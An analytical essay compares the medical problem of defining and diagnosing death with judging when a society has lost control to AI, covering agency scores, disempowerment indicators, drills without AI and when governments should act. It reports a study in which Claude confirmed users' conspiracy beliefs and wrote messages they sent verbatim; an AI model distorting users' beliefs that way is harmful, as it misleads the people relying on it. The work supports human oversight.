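In 1971 the biologist Robert Morison argued in *Science* that dying is a process and that any moment we choose as the moment of death is arbitrary. *Between life and death* (Charpier, 2023) describes the most extreme form of this view, in which dying begins when life does and ends when the last cell stops converting energy. Morison concluded that, without a moment of death to settle the matter, doctors have to judge for themselves whether a life is still worth prolonging.

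The physician and ethicist Leon Kass (1971) replied in the same issue that there was no need to abandon the idea of death as an event, and he accused Morison of confusing dying with ageing. Kass argued that if everyone has been dying since birth, then dying, ageing and living are all the same thing, and we need a new word for what happens at the end.

Kass also distinguished the death of the organism as a whole from the death of the whole organism. A body's tissues fail at different times, but the unity they formed could still end all at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death, defenders of the event view don't require anyone to recognise this moment when it comes, only that doctors can verify afterwards that it has passed.

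Those who side with Morison compare death to nightfall, which has no first moment. The comparison works only if death itself is gradual. Gradual dying is not enough, because a long illness can end abruptly.

Recordings from dying brains partly support both views. When a rat's brain loses its oxygen, its electrical activity speeds up briefly, slows down and goes flat within about a minute. Charpier stresses that none of these stages is a point of no return. If the brain remains without oxygen, a large, slow wave then marks the start of the process that kills the neurons, but they can recover if oxygen returns in time, and a different wave accompanies the recovery. Charpier therefore proposes a mixed model, a continuous decline punctuated by distinct events, with "twilight zones" between them. Even with these markers, nobody yet knows when recovery becomes impossible.

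Kass's complaint about ageing also applies to some accounts of losing control of AI. The reader who told Kokotajlo that people had already lost some influence in 1960 was reasoning as Morison did. If every failure to prepare for AI and every delegation to a machine counts as part of the loss, then "losing control" describes most of modern history.

Kass's other argument is less conclusive. A society's courts, ministries and schools could decline at different speeds while its ability to reset its goals ended on a single day, perhaps when it gave up the last working override. Kass is right that the gradual decline of these institutions doesn't prove that the ability declines gradually too. But it may still fade along with them if each institution can do some of the others' work.

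Kass also warned against letting the interests of relatives, transplant patients or "society" influence how doctors treat the dying. A case from this period shows why. In 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall, about 20 hours after he arrived at the hospital. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The surgeons won in 1972 on the grounds that Tucker was already dead because of the state of his brain. No American court had accepted this definition before (Clinton, 2025, *Defining Death Anew*). By then Kansas had passed the first law recognising brain death, at the request of its university's transplant programme.

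Clinton calls the single moment of death "an instrument of social functioning", because inheritance, burial and a doctor's duties all depend on it. That is a good reason to have a conventional line. The Tucker case is a reason to set the line beforehand and not leave the choice to people who benefit from where it falls.

### Emanuel's zone between life and death

In *Reexamining Death* (1995), the physician Linda Emanuel proposed replacing the strict division between life and death with an asymptotic model, in which life approaches zero without ever reaching it, like a quantity that halves every hour. Because this model has no moment when life reaches zero, Emanuel instead defined dying by a bounded zone of "residual states of life". She argued that the zone fits people's moral intuitions better than a single line and gives more sensitive guidance on how to treat the dying.

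*Death, treatment decisions and the permanent vegetative state* (Holland, Kitzinger and Kitzinger, 2014) provides some evidence about those intuitions. It draws on more than 50 interviews with relatives of people who had severe brain injuries, and concentrates on patients in a permanent vegetative state, who breathe unaided and have periods of wakefulness but have lost the capacity for consciousness. One man said that his brother had died on the day of the assault that injured him, but also that he would be heartbroken if his brother died. Another described his sister as "in no man's land".

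Holland and the Kitzingers argue that these relatives did not mean "dead" only as a metaphor, because families of minimally conscious patients also talk of having lost someone but do not struggle in the same way over whether that person is alive. This is reasonable evidence that the ordinary concept of death has borderline cases. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the patients themselves are in some third state, because people can be confused about a question that has a definite answer.

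Many writers on death would insist that there is a sharp line between life and death. Lizza lists among the standard assumptions of the biological view that every organism is either alive or dead, never both or neither. Replacing the line with a zone also creates two edges, each as hard to locate as the original line. I think this matters less than it seems, provided that nothing drastic depends on exactly where the edges are.

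The larger difficulty is that a zone doesn't tell anyone what to do with a patient who is in it.

### Halevy and Brody's separate lines

Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody answered that difficulty in 1993 by drawing a separate line for each thing people may want to know when they ask whether a patient is dead. Under their proposal, doctors may stop treatment on their own authority once the patient has irreversibly lost consciousness. Surgeons may take organs once the patient meets the usual bedside tests for brain death. Burial has to wait until the heart has stopped.

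Brody later described death as a "fuzzy set". In his view, some organisms are neither fully alive nor fully dead, though none can be fully both.

Critics reply that drawing several lines would cause confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on death gives the example of a family learning that "Grandmother is partly dead, but less dead than Grandfather". Most people also think of existence as all or nothing and assume that it ends at death. We could avoid the confusion by keeping "dead" for a point near the end of the process and still allowing surgeons to take organs earlier. But that means giving up the dead donor rule, and many doctors and donors would find that harder to accept than an untidy definition.

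Clinton's history also suggests that practical lines may last longer if people agree on what the lines are meant to protect. In the 1970s the philosopher Richard Roelofs separated the question of whether brain death really is a kind of death from the question of whether doctors should treat it as one, and thought that doctors could leave the first to philosophers. The Uniform Determination of Death Act took a similar approach and won wide support, but Clinton blames its drafters' silence about the underlying concept for much of the ambiguity that remains.

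### Chiong's process of elimination

Chiong doubts that death has a strict definition but thinks that society can still choose a standard. It should first reject any standard with highly implausible results, then pick the most practical of those left. Chiong keeps the whole-brain standard but rejects the higher-brain standard, because it counts a vegetative patient who breathes unaided as dead, and the traditional heart-and-lung standard, because it could in principle count a conscious person as dead.

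Philosophers' failure to find an adequate definition so far doesn't prove that none exists. The method also relies on agreement about which results are implausible. Tony Bland was a vegetative patient at the centre of a landmark British case. His neurologist, James Howe, told the interviewers that Bland was already dead before treatment stopped, so Howe would not have rejected the higher-brain standard for the reason Chiong gives. Elimination works best on extreme cases, where nearly everyone agrees.

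### A bounded zone for control

We need extreme cases to find the edges of a zone. Some definitions of control are too strict to be plausible, such as one on which a country has lost control because software issues its parking fines, and some are too generous, such as one on which people keep control as long as they choose their own dinner. Once we discard these, the zone consists of the societies that have lost control under some of the remaining definitions but not under others.

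A society is clearly in control if its people can do two things in every essential domain (food, power, money, law and defence). They can change the AI systems' goals, even against the systems' advice, and see the change take effect. They can also run a basic version of each service without the systems they are overruling. A society can meet both conditions and still automate a great deal.

The upper edge of the zone is the point where this stops being true of at least one essential domain. After that, people who think control requires independence from AI will say that some control has been lost, while people who care only whether votes and orders still take effect may say that none has.

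At the other end, a society has clearly lost control if no group of its people, however united and whatever they were willing to sacrifice, could change the aims of any essential system. Control would then be lost by all these standards, even Bales's generous one, on which one human dictator is enough to save humanity from disenfranchisement. People living under AI rule could still choose their meals and perhaps their mayor, so their influence might never reach zero, as in Emanuel's model. The lower edge therefore depends on whether they have enough influence left to change an essential system.

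Many different societies would fall inside the zone. One might be able to overrule the AI that runs its courts but not the AI that runs its power grid. Another could overrule all its systems, but only with help from a second AI system. A third could switch its systems off, but its people would go hungry for a winter. In a fourth, only a thousand owners could order a shutdown.

In the country that automated its tax and welfare offices, the national government's last year to act ranged from 2034, if it needed 12,000 experienced officials, to 2051, if it needed 2,000. The government could regain control under every specification until 2034 and under none after 2051. If all these specifications are reasonable, then for the roughly 17 years in between, whether it could regain control depends on which one is used.

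The length of the zone also depends on how fast the country declines. If 30% of the officials left each year instead of 10%, their number would fall from 12,000 to 2,000 in about five years. The concept of control would be just as vague, but this would matter less because fewer years would be in dispute.

### Halting, recovering and giving up

Halevy and Brody's approach can then assign a line to each decision the country has to make:

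| Decision | Where the line belongs | In the imaginary country | Cost of acting wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt further delegation | The upper edge of the zone | 12,000 officials, in 2034 | Lost savings, which the country can start making again later |
| Start emergency recovery | While the intended plan would still work | Above 8,000 officials, so no later than 2038 | Disruption and expense |
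| Abandon recovery and adapt | Beyond the lower edge, with no new means in prospect | Below 2,000 officials, after 2051 | Control that people could have regained |

The government can reverse an unnecessary halt within a year, so a halt is justified if control is slipping under even one reasonable definition. Giving up is much harder to reverse, so it is justified only once even the most modest acceptable plan, a simple tax and a flat payment to everyone, has become impossible.

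Emergency recovery is different because it has a deadline. The government cannot wait until every definition agrees that it has lost control, since the plan would no longer work by then. (How far ahead of the deadline it should begin depends on the uncertainty in its estimates.)

Having several lines could cause confusion about control, as it could about death. A company might argue that the country is officially still in control because nobody has given up on recovery, while the opposition argues that it has officially lost control because delegation has stopped. To avoid this, each line should be named after the action it triggers. The government could reserve "lost control" for societies beyond the lower edge, just as doctors could reserve "dead" for the end of dying.

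The sorites argument will come up wherever the line is drawn. When the number of officials drops to 11,999, a minister will point out that this is practically the same as 12,000 and ask for one more project. The minister will be right that the difference is tiny, but the same argument will apply at 11,998 and at every lower number. The line is useful because people keep to it, even though nothing special happens at 12,000.

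### Scoring human agency from 0 to 1

In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki score human agency from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means people have no meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and 1 means their influence is strong and effective. To have meaningful agency, people need to be able in practice, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, but they don't need to supervise every action.

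Sienicki and Sienicki decline to name a universal threshold, and they warn that the scale shows a direction but is not calibrated. No cut-off on the score alone could mark a point of no return, because the score describes how much influence people have now. They use a separate quantity for the probability that people will keep or regain that influence, given some hazardous process. A society that scores 0.2 might have an excellent chance of recovering, while one that scores 0.6 might have almost none. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even a low estimated chance of recovery would not show that the loss was irreversible.

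Still, a government can't act on a score until it has decided at which values to act. It could set a different value for each decision, but it would first have to calibrate the scale. Stix and colleagues had a similar problem when they plotted severity and persistence on axes from 0 to 100, which they described as arbitrary. Such axes can rank events, but the distances between the events mean little.

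This becomes serious when somebody combines several kinds of influence into one score. Suppose society A scores 0.9 for political influence and 0.1 for economic influence, and society B scores 0.45 for both. A has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45. Taking the square root of every score keeps the scores in the same order, but A's become 0.95 and 0.32 and B's both become 0.67, so B now has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.63. If the original scores showed only which society had more of each kind of influence, there is no reason to prefer one ranking to the other.

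When a vague concept has several dimensions, it is often hard to rank cases by how well they fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in its discussion of degrees of truth. If two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness or saturation, we may be unable to say which is redder. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether a society with strong elections and no economic leverage has more control over AI than one with a little of each.

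An average also assumes that one kind of influence can make up for the loss of another. Elections sometimes do this, as they did in Norway after the country found oil, but they can't if companies can use their wealth to capture the legislature.

It is better to keep the scores separate and base each decision on the relevant ones. Suppose a country scores 0.7 for political influence, 0.3 for cultural influence and 0.1 for economic influence. The economic score is a reason to stop delegating economic decisions to AI now. But people who can still pass and enforce laws may be able to rebuild their economic and cultural influence, so the political score is a reason not to give up. The average of 0.37 hides both reasons because it suggests a moderate problem everywhere.

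Sienicki and Sienicki do something similar at a higher level. They describe a society's condition by its biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency, which they say need not share a scale. They don't specify how the agency score should account for the distribution of influence. In the country run by a thousand owners, the score would be 1 if it measured only whether any humans could steer. If it were an average over ten million citizens, with each owner scoring 1 and everyone else 0, it would be about 0.0001.

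## Testing whether the point has been passed

A government that has assigned a line to each decision still has to find out which lines its country has crossed. It can count experienced officials, but the count matters only as a sign of whether a recovery plan would work, which nobody can observe directly. Doctors diagnosing brain death can't directly observe that a brain will never work again either, so they infer it from several tests, done in an order that makes it hard to mistake a living patient for a dead one.

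### How doctors limit error

Merck Manuals' *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* describes the American procedure. Doctors must first know what caused the coma, and the cause must be severe enough to explain a permanent loss of all brain function. They then rule out factors that can mimic brain death, including sedatives, illegal drugs, disturbed blood chemistry, low blood pressure and a body temperature below 36°C. *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death* says that if the patient was very cold, doctors may have to wait at least 24 hours after warming the body.

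Next the doctors test the reflexes that a working brainstem normally produces. They shine a light into the pupils, touch the corneas, turn the head, put ice water against the eardrums and try to provoke a cough or a gag.

The apnea test comes last. Doctors give the patient pure oxygen for at least ten minutes, disconnect the ventilator and watch for a breath. Carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, which is normally a very strong signal to breathe. If the patient hasn't taken a breath by the time carbon dioxide has reached 60 mmHg and risen at least 20 mmHg above its usual level, the result supports a diagnosis of brain death. If an injury rules out part of the examination, doctors can look for blood flow or electrical activity in the brain.

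Some countries also make doctors repeat the whole process. *Clinical utility and limitations of transcranial Doppler in evaluating pediatric brain death* describes China's rules for children, which require two sets of examinations, 12 hours apart for most children and 24 hours apart for infants under one.

These precautions seem to work well. *Predictive Hypoxemic Threshold for Tolerating the Apnea Test* states that there are no published reports of neurological recovery after a diagnosis under the American criteria. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of these patients soon donate organs or come off the ventilator, which leaves little time to discover a mistake. Practice also varies, according to Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues (2026) in *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults*, and even a perfect procedure can't prevent errors by doctors who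 skip part of it.

### Hearts that restart by themselves

For organ donors whose hearts have stopped, the main precaution is to wait, usually for five minutes. Until recently there was little evidence that this was long enough. *Resumption of Cardiac Activity after Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Measures* (Dhanani et al., 2021) reports on 631 adults who died after doctors withdrew life support in 20 intensive care units in Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands.

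They had complete recordings of blood pressure and heart rhythm for 480 of these patients. They counted a restart whenever at least one heartbeat produced a measurable pulse after at least a minute with no pulse. This happened in 67 patients (14%). The longest pause before a restart was 4 minutes 20 seconds. About half of the 67 had a restart that lasted a single beat, but one restart lasted more than 13 minutes. None of the 67 regained consciousness or survived.

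The results support the five-minute wait, though the longest pause before a restart was only 40 seconds shorter than that. They count against the two-minute wait that some hospitals use, since 22 of the 77 restarts (a few patients had more than one) came after more than two minutes without a pulse.

Among the 432 patients whose recordings continued for half an hour, no heart restarted after five minutes. Dhanani and colleagues estimate that the probability of a later restart is below 1%, but it could still be above zero. If one heart in 200 restarted after five minutes, a study of this size would have about an 11% chance of including no such case. The result also applies only to patients who die without a final attempt at resuscitation. After failed resuscitation, a heart has restarted as long as ten minutes later.

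Bedside staff correctly noticed only five of the 67 cases, so restarts would have seemed very rare without the recordings. The study tested only whether hearts restart unaided. It therefore supports the claim that a donor's loss of circulation is permanent after five minutes if nobody intervenes, but it doesn't show that the loss is irreversible.

### The disputed case of Jahi McMath

The case of Jahi McMath, who received two dates of death, is the most serious challenge to the reliability of brain death testing. In December 2013, when she was 13, she bled heavily after throat surgery in Oakland, California, and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it but declared her brain-dead three days later. A judge appointed an outside neurologist, who examined her and agreed. A scan showed no blood flow in her brain, and a recording showed no electrical activity.

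Her family rejected the diagnosis and took her to New Jersey, where the law allows a religious objection to brain death. She remained on a ventilator there until 2018. During that time she went through puberty, which normally depends on the hypothalamus. A scan in 2014 showed that large parts of her brain were intact, although a brain without blood flow for months usually liquefies. Her family filmed her apparently moving a hand or foot when her mother asked her to.

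The neurologist Alan Shewmon studied the videos and concluded that she was sometimes minimally conscious. He suggested that in 2013 blood flow to her brain was too low for the brain to function or for the scan to detect, but high enough to keep much of the tissue alive. If he was right, her doctors reached the wrong conclusion even though they followed the procedure correctly.

The court's neurologist replied that none of the new evidence showed she had been misdiagnosed. Her family had chosen which videos to share, the spinal cord can produce movements without the brain, and she did not respond when Shewmon examined her in person. The intact brain tissue is harder to explain away than the videos, but tissue can survive without functioning. Nobody ever repeated the full examination, including the apnea test, though doing so might have settled the matter.

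### A test that may harm the patient

In *Revising the Legal Standard for Determining Death*, a Hastings Center essay, Shewmon and the ethicist Franklin Miller argue that the apnea test offers the patient no benefit, does not reliably show whether the brain can still trigger breathing, and could cause brain death in someone who isn't yet brain-dead. The carbon dioxide that builds up during the test widens the blood vessels in the brain. If the brain is already swollen, this can raise the pressure enough to cut off any remaining blood flow.

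The essay opposed a proposal to let doctors perform the test over a family's objections. Shewmon and Miller report that 107 experts signed a statement against the proposal, even though the signatories disagreed about what death is. Shewmon and Miller also warn that doctors who follow the guidelines may sometimes declare a living patient dead, and that nobody knows how often.

Doctors reduce the danger by testing the reflexes first and reconnecting the ventilator if blood pressure or oxygen falls too low or the heartbeat becomes irregular. But the objection is strongest for the patients the test is supposed to protect, those who seem brain-dead but still have some brain function, because they have the most to lose if the test goes wrong.

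### Sahoo's five indicators

No comparable procedure exists for a society that may have lost control to AI. Sahoo models human capacity with an equation that has no term for recovery, but also proposes five indicators that this capacity is eroding. The indicators still need testing, as Sahoo acknowledges, and some could improve while control was disappearing.

One measure is the time people take to decide divided by the time AI takes to make a recommendation. Sahoo expects a rising ratio to predict a loss of capacity. Suppose officials take ten days over a decision, and the time the AI system needs to make a recommendation falls from one day to one hour. The ratio rises from 10 to 240, although the officials are no less capable. If they then stop reading the recommendations and approve each one within a minute, the ratio falls below 1 just as they give up control.

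Another indicator is how long experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention, compared with jobs in agencies that respond to crises. Rapid turnover destroys knowledge, but long service isn't always a good sign. The imaginary country that automated its tax and welfare offices hires no new officials, so if people leave at the same rate whatever their length of service, the median length of service rises by a year every year. By this measure, the country would seem to keep improving until almost no officials were left.

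The rate at which people challenge AI decisions is more informative, but a fall in that rate has two possible causes. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 mistakes a year and people challenge half of them. If the system improves and makes only 200 mistakes, and people still challenge half, challenges fall from 500 to 100. Challenges also fall to 100 if the system still makes 1,000 mistakes but people challenge only a tenth of them.

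An authority could tell these apart by planting known errors and counting how many of them people catch. Airports already test their staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The authority would also need to record how many challenges succeed. Sahoo warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution uses its appeals process to justify handing more decisions to AI, even though almost no appeals succeed.

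The remaining two indicators are the ability of institutions to coordinate without AI and a drift of policy towards goals that no group of people has endorsed. If ministries always coordinate through AI, nobody can observe how well they would do without it. Drift is hard to attribute to AI because lobbying produced unpopular policies long before AI existed. It could also go undetected if AI systems changed what people wanted.

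### Labour's share of income

Statistical agencies already publish labour's share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, but they calculate it in different ways. Some count only employees' earnings, while others add part of self-employed people's income. Some subtract depreciation, the value that buildings and machines lose each year, from total income before dividing by it.

Suppose an economy has a total income of 100, in which employees earn 50, the self-employed earn 9 and depreciation is 16. Employees' share of the total is 50%. Counting two-thirds of self-employed income as pay for work raises labour's share to 56%, and also subtracting depreciation from the total raises it to 67%. Anyone who compared an old figure calculated the third way with a new one calculated the first way would wrongly conclude that labour's share had fallen from 67% to 50%.

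Labour's share of income can be misleading even when it is measured consistently. It might fall because rents rose, or hold steady while a few thousand extremely well-paid people replaced millions of ordinary workers. It also leaves out political power, which Norwegians kept after oil money arrived. A sharp fall would show that people had lost economic leverage, but not whether they could still vote to change the system.

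### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of disempowerment in real AI use, looked at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

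In a study of conversations with Claude, researchers called a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. An AI system read each conversation that passed an initial screening and rated its potential to cause each of these problems as none, mild, moderate or severe. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that the government or their relatives were conspiring against them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

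Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of all conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these two figures lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it.

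Rates this low are also accurate only if the classifier produces very few false positives. If it wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

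In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because different people were giving feedback. Users also rated the conversations with this potential more favorably than average, which suggests that satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to detect disempowerment.

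The study is valuable evidence about how people use AI, but it can't locate a point of no return because its definition of disempowerment, as Sharma and colleagues explain, "concerns outcomes, not capacities". Someone who lets Claude write a misleading letter to the council is disempowered on that occasion but could still write the next letter alone. And a population could still have accurate beliefs and authentic values after losing every means of acting on them. Sharma's team describes the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more permanent and structural than the kind the study measured.

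### The planned Gradual Disempowerment Index

A structural index has been under discussion since at least August 2025, when David Duvenaud, a co-author of both papers, described it to 80,000 Hours. Its developers included Jan Kulveit and Deger Turan, head of the forecasting platform Metaculus. They wanted to write concrete questions about whether people would lose control, so that experts and skilled forecasters could assign probabilities to the answers.

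Metaculus already has an index of this kind for threats to American democracy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, it combined 153 questions, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. The index rises when forecasters raise their probabilities. In July 2026, Metaculus listed this index and two others, on the spread of AI and on readiness for artificial general intelligence. It listed none on gradual disempowerment, so the proposed index probably doesn't exist yet.

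Duvenaud explained why such an index is hard to build. Its designers would first need a way to tell when a population is failing to get what it wants. He once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, because a steep fall in cases might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality, but it might also mean that public health had improved. He also expects people to fight over definitions. If the index tracked humans' share of GDP, for example, human-AI hybrids might campaign to count as human. He compared a disempowered society to a turkey that takes each day's feeding as more evidence that the farmer is on its side.

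A separate website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government. These may show how exposed a society is, but people could still have the power to overrule AI even if its role were very large.

### Power that nobody uses

The British monarch last refused to approve a law passed by Parliament in 1708. In theory the monarch could refuse the next one. Most people assume that Parliament would get its way, but more than 300 years of routine approval can't prove it.

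Until 1990, nobody had needed to find out whether King Baudouin of Belgium could veto a law by refusing to sign it. That year he refused, on grounds of conscience, to sign a law permitting abortion. The government declared him temporarily unable to reign and signed the law itself, and parliament restored him to the throne the next day. This wasn't a real contest, because Baudouin had wanted a way around the deadlock.

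Power over AI could be equally hard to observe. A regulator might never have shut down an AI system because companies obey it for fear of a shutdown, or because its staff know a shutdown order would fail. The record would be the same in both cases. The regulator might also not know whether an order would work. It may have to issue one to discover that it can't enforce it, because a court suspends the order, the replacement service doesn't work, or the minister gives in after two days of complaints.

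This is why the usual indicators show so little about *R*(*t*), the chance that the best available plan would restore control. They record what people do, whereas *R*(*t*) depends on what would happen if people tried something else. This problem is hard to avoid in a forecasting index. The question "Will the government switch off its welfare AI by 2035?" eventually has an answer, but we can't find out whether the government could do so successfully unless somebody tries.

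Officials also have a reason not to test their power, since a public failure would show companies that they can ignore the next order. Agencies that are less confident of their power may be more reluctant to test it.

### Drills without AI

The most direct way to find out whether people can run a service without AI is to make them do so for a short time. Hospitals already practise working without electronic records, and pilots practise flying by hand. Ukraine had an unplanned test of this kind in December 2015, when hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand.

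A drill, like the apnea test, briefly removes support to see whether an underlying ability is still there, and it can cause the harm it is meant to detect. If a hospital turns off its diagnostic AI for a day, a patient might die of something the AI would have caught. Medical precautions would help here too. Organisers could build up reserves beforehand, as doctors do with oxygen, start with services that are less dangerous to interrupt, and agree on when to switch the AI back on.

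Drills, however, have a much better balance of benefit and risk. The apnea test does nothing for the patient, but a drill helps maintain the ability it measures, because it gives staff practice and may reveal a missing manual or an expired password while there is still time to fix the problem.

Passing a drill can be falsely reassuring, especially if the drill is small. In the imaginary country, the government needs 8,000 experienced officials to take back tax and welfare nationwide. A drill in one-tenth of the country would need only 800, and the government could bring in the best people from everywhere else. It could therefore pass the drill every year until 2060, although from 2038 it would no longer be able to take back the whole system. To be informative, the drill would have to use only a tenth of the remaining officials.

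A short drill can also understate dependence on AI, because staff who work without it on Tuesday may still rely on schedules and forecasts it produced on Monday. A longer drill would outlast those schedules and forecasts, but would be riskier and more expensive.

A failed drill doesn't prove that the ability is gone. Engineers who could regain it with three weeks of retraining would still fail on the first day. The organisers should retrain them and repeat the drill before drawing any conclusion. Otherwise ministers might conclude from the failure that the country can't do without AI, and they might cut the remaining human staff.

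Running a service is also different from deciding what it is for. To test whether it can still decide, a government could order a change that the AI system advises against, such as a higher payment to one group of pensioners, and check three months later whether they received the money. This would be cheap and fairly safe. But a company that allowed a small change might still fight one that threatened its profits, so the test would mainly be evidence about changes of a similar size.

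### Slow recovery as a warning

Some systems show measurable warning signs before they tip. As a system approaches its threshold, the forces that return it to normal weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Scientists call this critical slowing down. They can look for it without disturbing the system, because the slowing makes each measurement more similar to the last (higher autocorrelation) and random fluctuations larger (higher variance).

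The invented model of human capacity behaves this way. Its threshold is an erosion rate, *d*, of 0.5. Suppose a society is at its stable level when a small shock, such as a strike or a computer failure, slightly reduces its capacity. The table shows how long the society takes to recover about 63% of the loss.

| Erosion rate *d* | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.45 | 5.1 |
| 0.49 | 10.3 |
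| 0.499 | 31.7 |

The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in Michigan. They gradually added predatory bass, which changed the food web, and reported in 2011 that warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. They left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison.

The signal can also fail to appear. In 2010, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen looked for it in the periods before the abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland's ice and did not find it. They concluded that random fluctuations had pushed the climate from one state to the other without a gradual approach to a threshold. Later researchers, however, reported some warning signs in the same kind of data.

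A sudden change in conditions gives no warning either. If people in the invented model raise *d* from 0.4 to 0.6 in one step, they pass the threshold without spending time near it. The signal also can't warn of a deadline in a decline that has no threshold. In the imaginary country, for example, the number of officials falls by 10% a year both before and after the 2038 deadline.

False alarms are possible too. A tax office might take longer to clear its backlog after each computer failure because parliament cut its budget, or because the failures were getting worse. Short records make false alarms harder to rule out. With 20 yearly figures, an estimate of autocorrelation typically has a margin of error of about 0.4, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

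Even a correct warning would concern the threshold, and people who pass it may still have time to turn back.

### What a positive result would mean

Suppose someone combined the best of these methods into a single test of whether a society had passed its point of no return. Before the test, experts think there is a 5% chance that it has. The test gives a positive result for 90% of societies that have passed the point and 10% of those that haven't.

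If 50 of 1,000 societies have passed the point of no return and a test is right 90% of the time, 45 of those 50 will test positive, and so will 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 positive results are correct, so a society that tests positive has about a 32% chance of having passed the point. A negative result is much more conclusive, lowering the chance from 5% to about 0.6%.

Reducing false positives would improve the test most. If the test caught every society that had passed the point, the chance that a positive result was correct would rise only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would instead raise that chance to 83%. Doctors therefore have good reason to rule out sedatives and low body temperature before they test anything else, and a government should likewise check whether a failed drill had an ordinary cause, such as a flu outbreak or a lack of practice.

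Repeating the test also helps, but only if the second result could be wrong for different reasons than the first. A second positive result raises the chance that the point has been passed from 32% to 81% if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If staff failed both drills because nobody had retrained them, the second failure adds almost no evidence that the point has been passed.

The largest difference from medicine is that doctors can estimate these numbers from observed cases. Dhanani and colleagues could say how often hearts restart because they had recordings from 480 deaths. Brain death is harder to check, as the argument over McMath shows, but doctors have examined many thousands of patients, including many who turned out to be alive. Nobody has seen a civilisation lose control to AI, so the 5%, 90% and 10% in this example are invented, and no one can currently replace them with measured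 values.

Researchers could get some evidence from smaller cases by following companies, hospitals and town councils that hand a service to AI and later try to take it back. They could then check which indicators predicted success. But a town in difficulty can borrow staff from its neighbours or ask the national government for money. A test that worked well for towns might therefore overestimate the chance of recovery for a whole society, which would have no outside help.

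## When to act while the threshold is uncertain

No existing test can establish that a country has passed its point of no return, and a positive result would come too late to help. A government that wants to keep control therefore needs an action trigger, which is a level of evidence, agreed beforehand, at which it starts to respond. To set one, it needs to estimate when the point of no return will come, how wrong that estimate might be, and how long the response will take to work.

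### Working back from year 20

Suppose experts estimate that a country will reach its point of no return in year 20. Their uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four years, and the government will accept a 5% chance of being too late. Five percent of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the response must be in force by year 20 − 1.645 × 4 = 13.4. If it takes three years to set up, the government must begin by year 10.4, almost a decade before the date the experts consider most likely.

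A government that began preparing in year 17, to be ready in year 20, would have a 50% chance of being too late. If it began in year 20, the chance would be 77%.

The table shows the last year to begin for other levels of risk, and for experts who are half as precise.

| Accepted chance of being too late | Standard deviation of 4 years | Standard deviation of 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.0 | 17.0 |
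| 25% | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| 10% | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 7.7 | 1.6 years ago |

Uncertainty about when the point of no return will come is a reason to act sooner, though people often treat it as a reason to wait, because a less precise estimate leaves a greater chance that the point will come early. Better forecasting can allow a later start. If the deadline for action is the date by which there is a 5% chance that the point has passed, halving the standard deviation of the estimate from eight years to four makes that deadline more than six years later.

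Preparation also lets a government wait longer before acting. Stix and colleagues call for emergency plans that governments can put into effect easily. If such a plan cut the setup time from three years to one, the government could wait until year 12.4 instead of 10.4 to begin, even if its forecasts didn't improve.

A trigger can be a measurement instead of a date. In the imaginary country that automated its tax and welfare offices, the government needs 8,000 experienced officials to take the work back, and 10% of them leave each year. If the response takes three years, the government has to begin when about 11,000 are left. But if departures rise to 20% a year, the number will fall from 11,000 to 8,000 in about 17 months, before the response is finished. A better rule would be to begin when the projected time until only 8,000 remain falls to three years plus a margin for error, and to update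 the projection every year.

### Eighteen months to take effect

Laws can take a long time to come into force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives. The act would let a government body limit how fast companies' AI systems improve and require companies to keep "meaningful human oversight". Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim considers a very long wait given the pace of AI.

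In the example, a law with this delay would have to pass by year 11.9. If Congress took two years to pass it, its sponsors would have to start by year 9.9.

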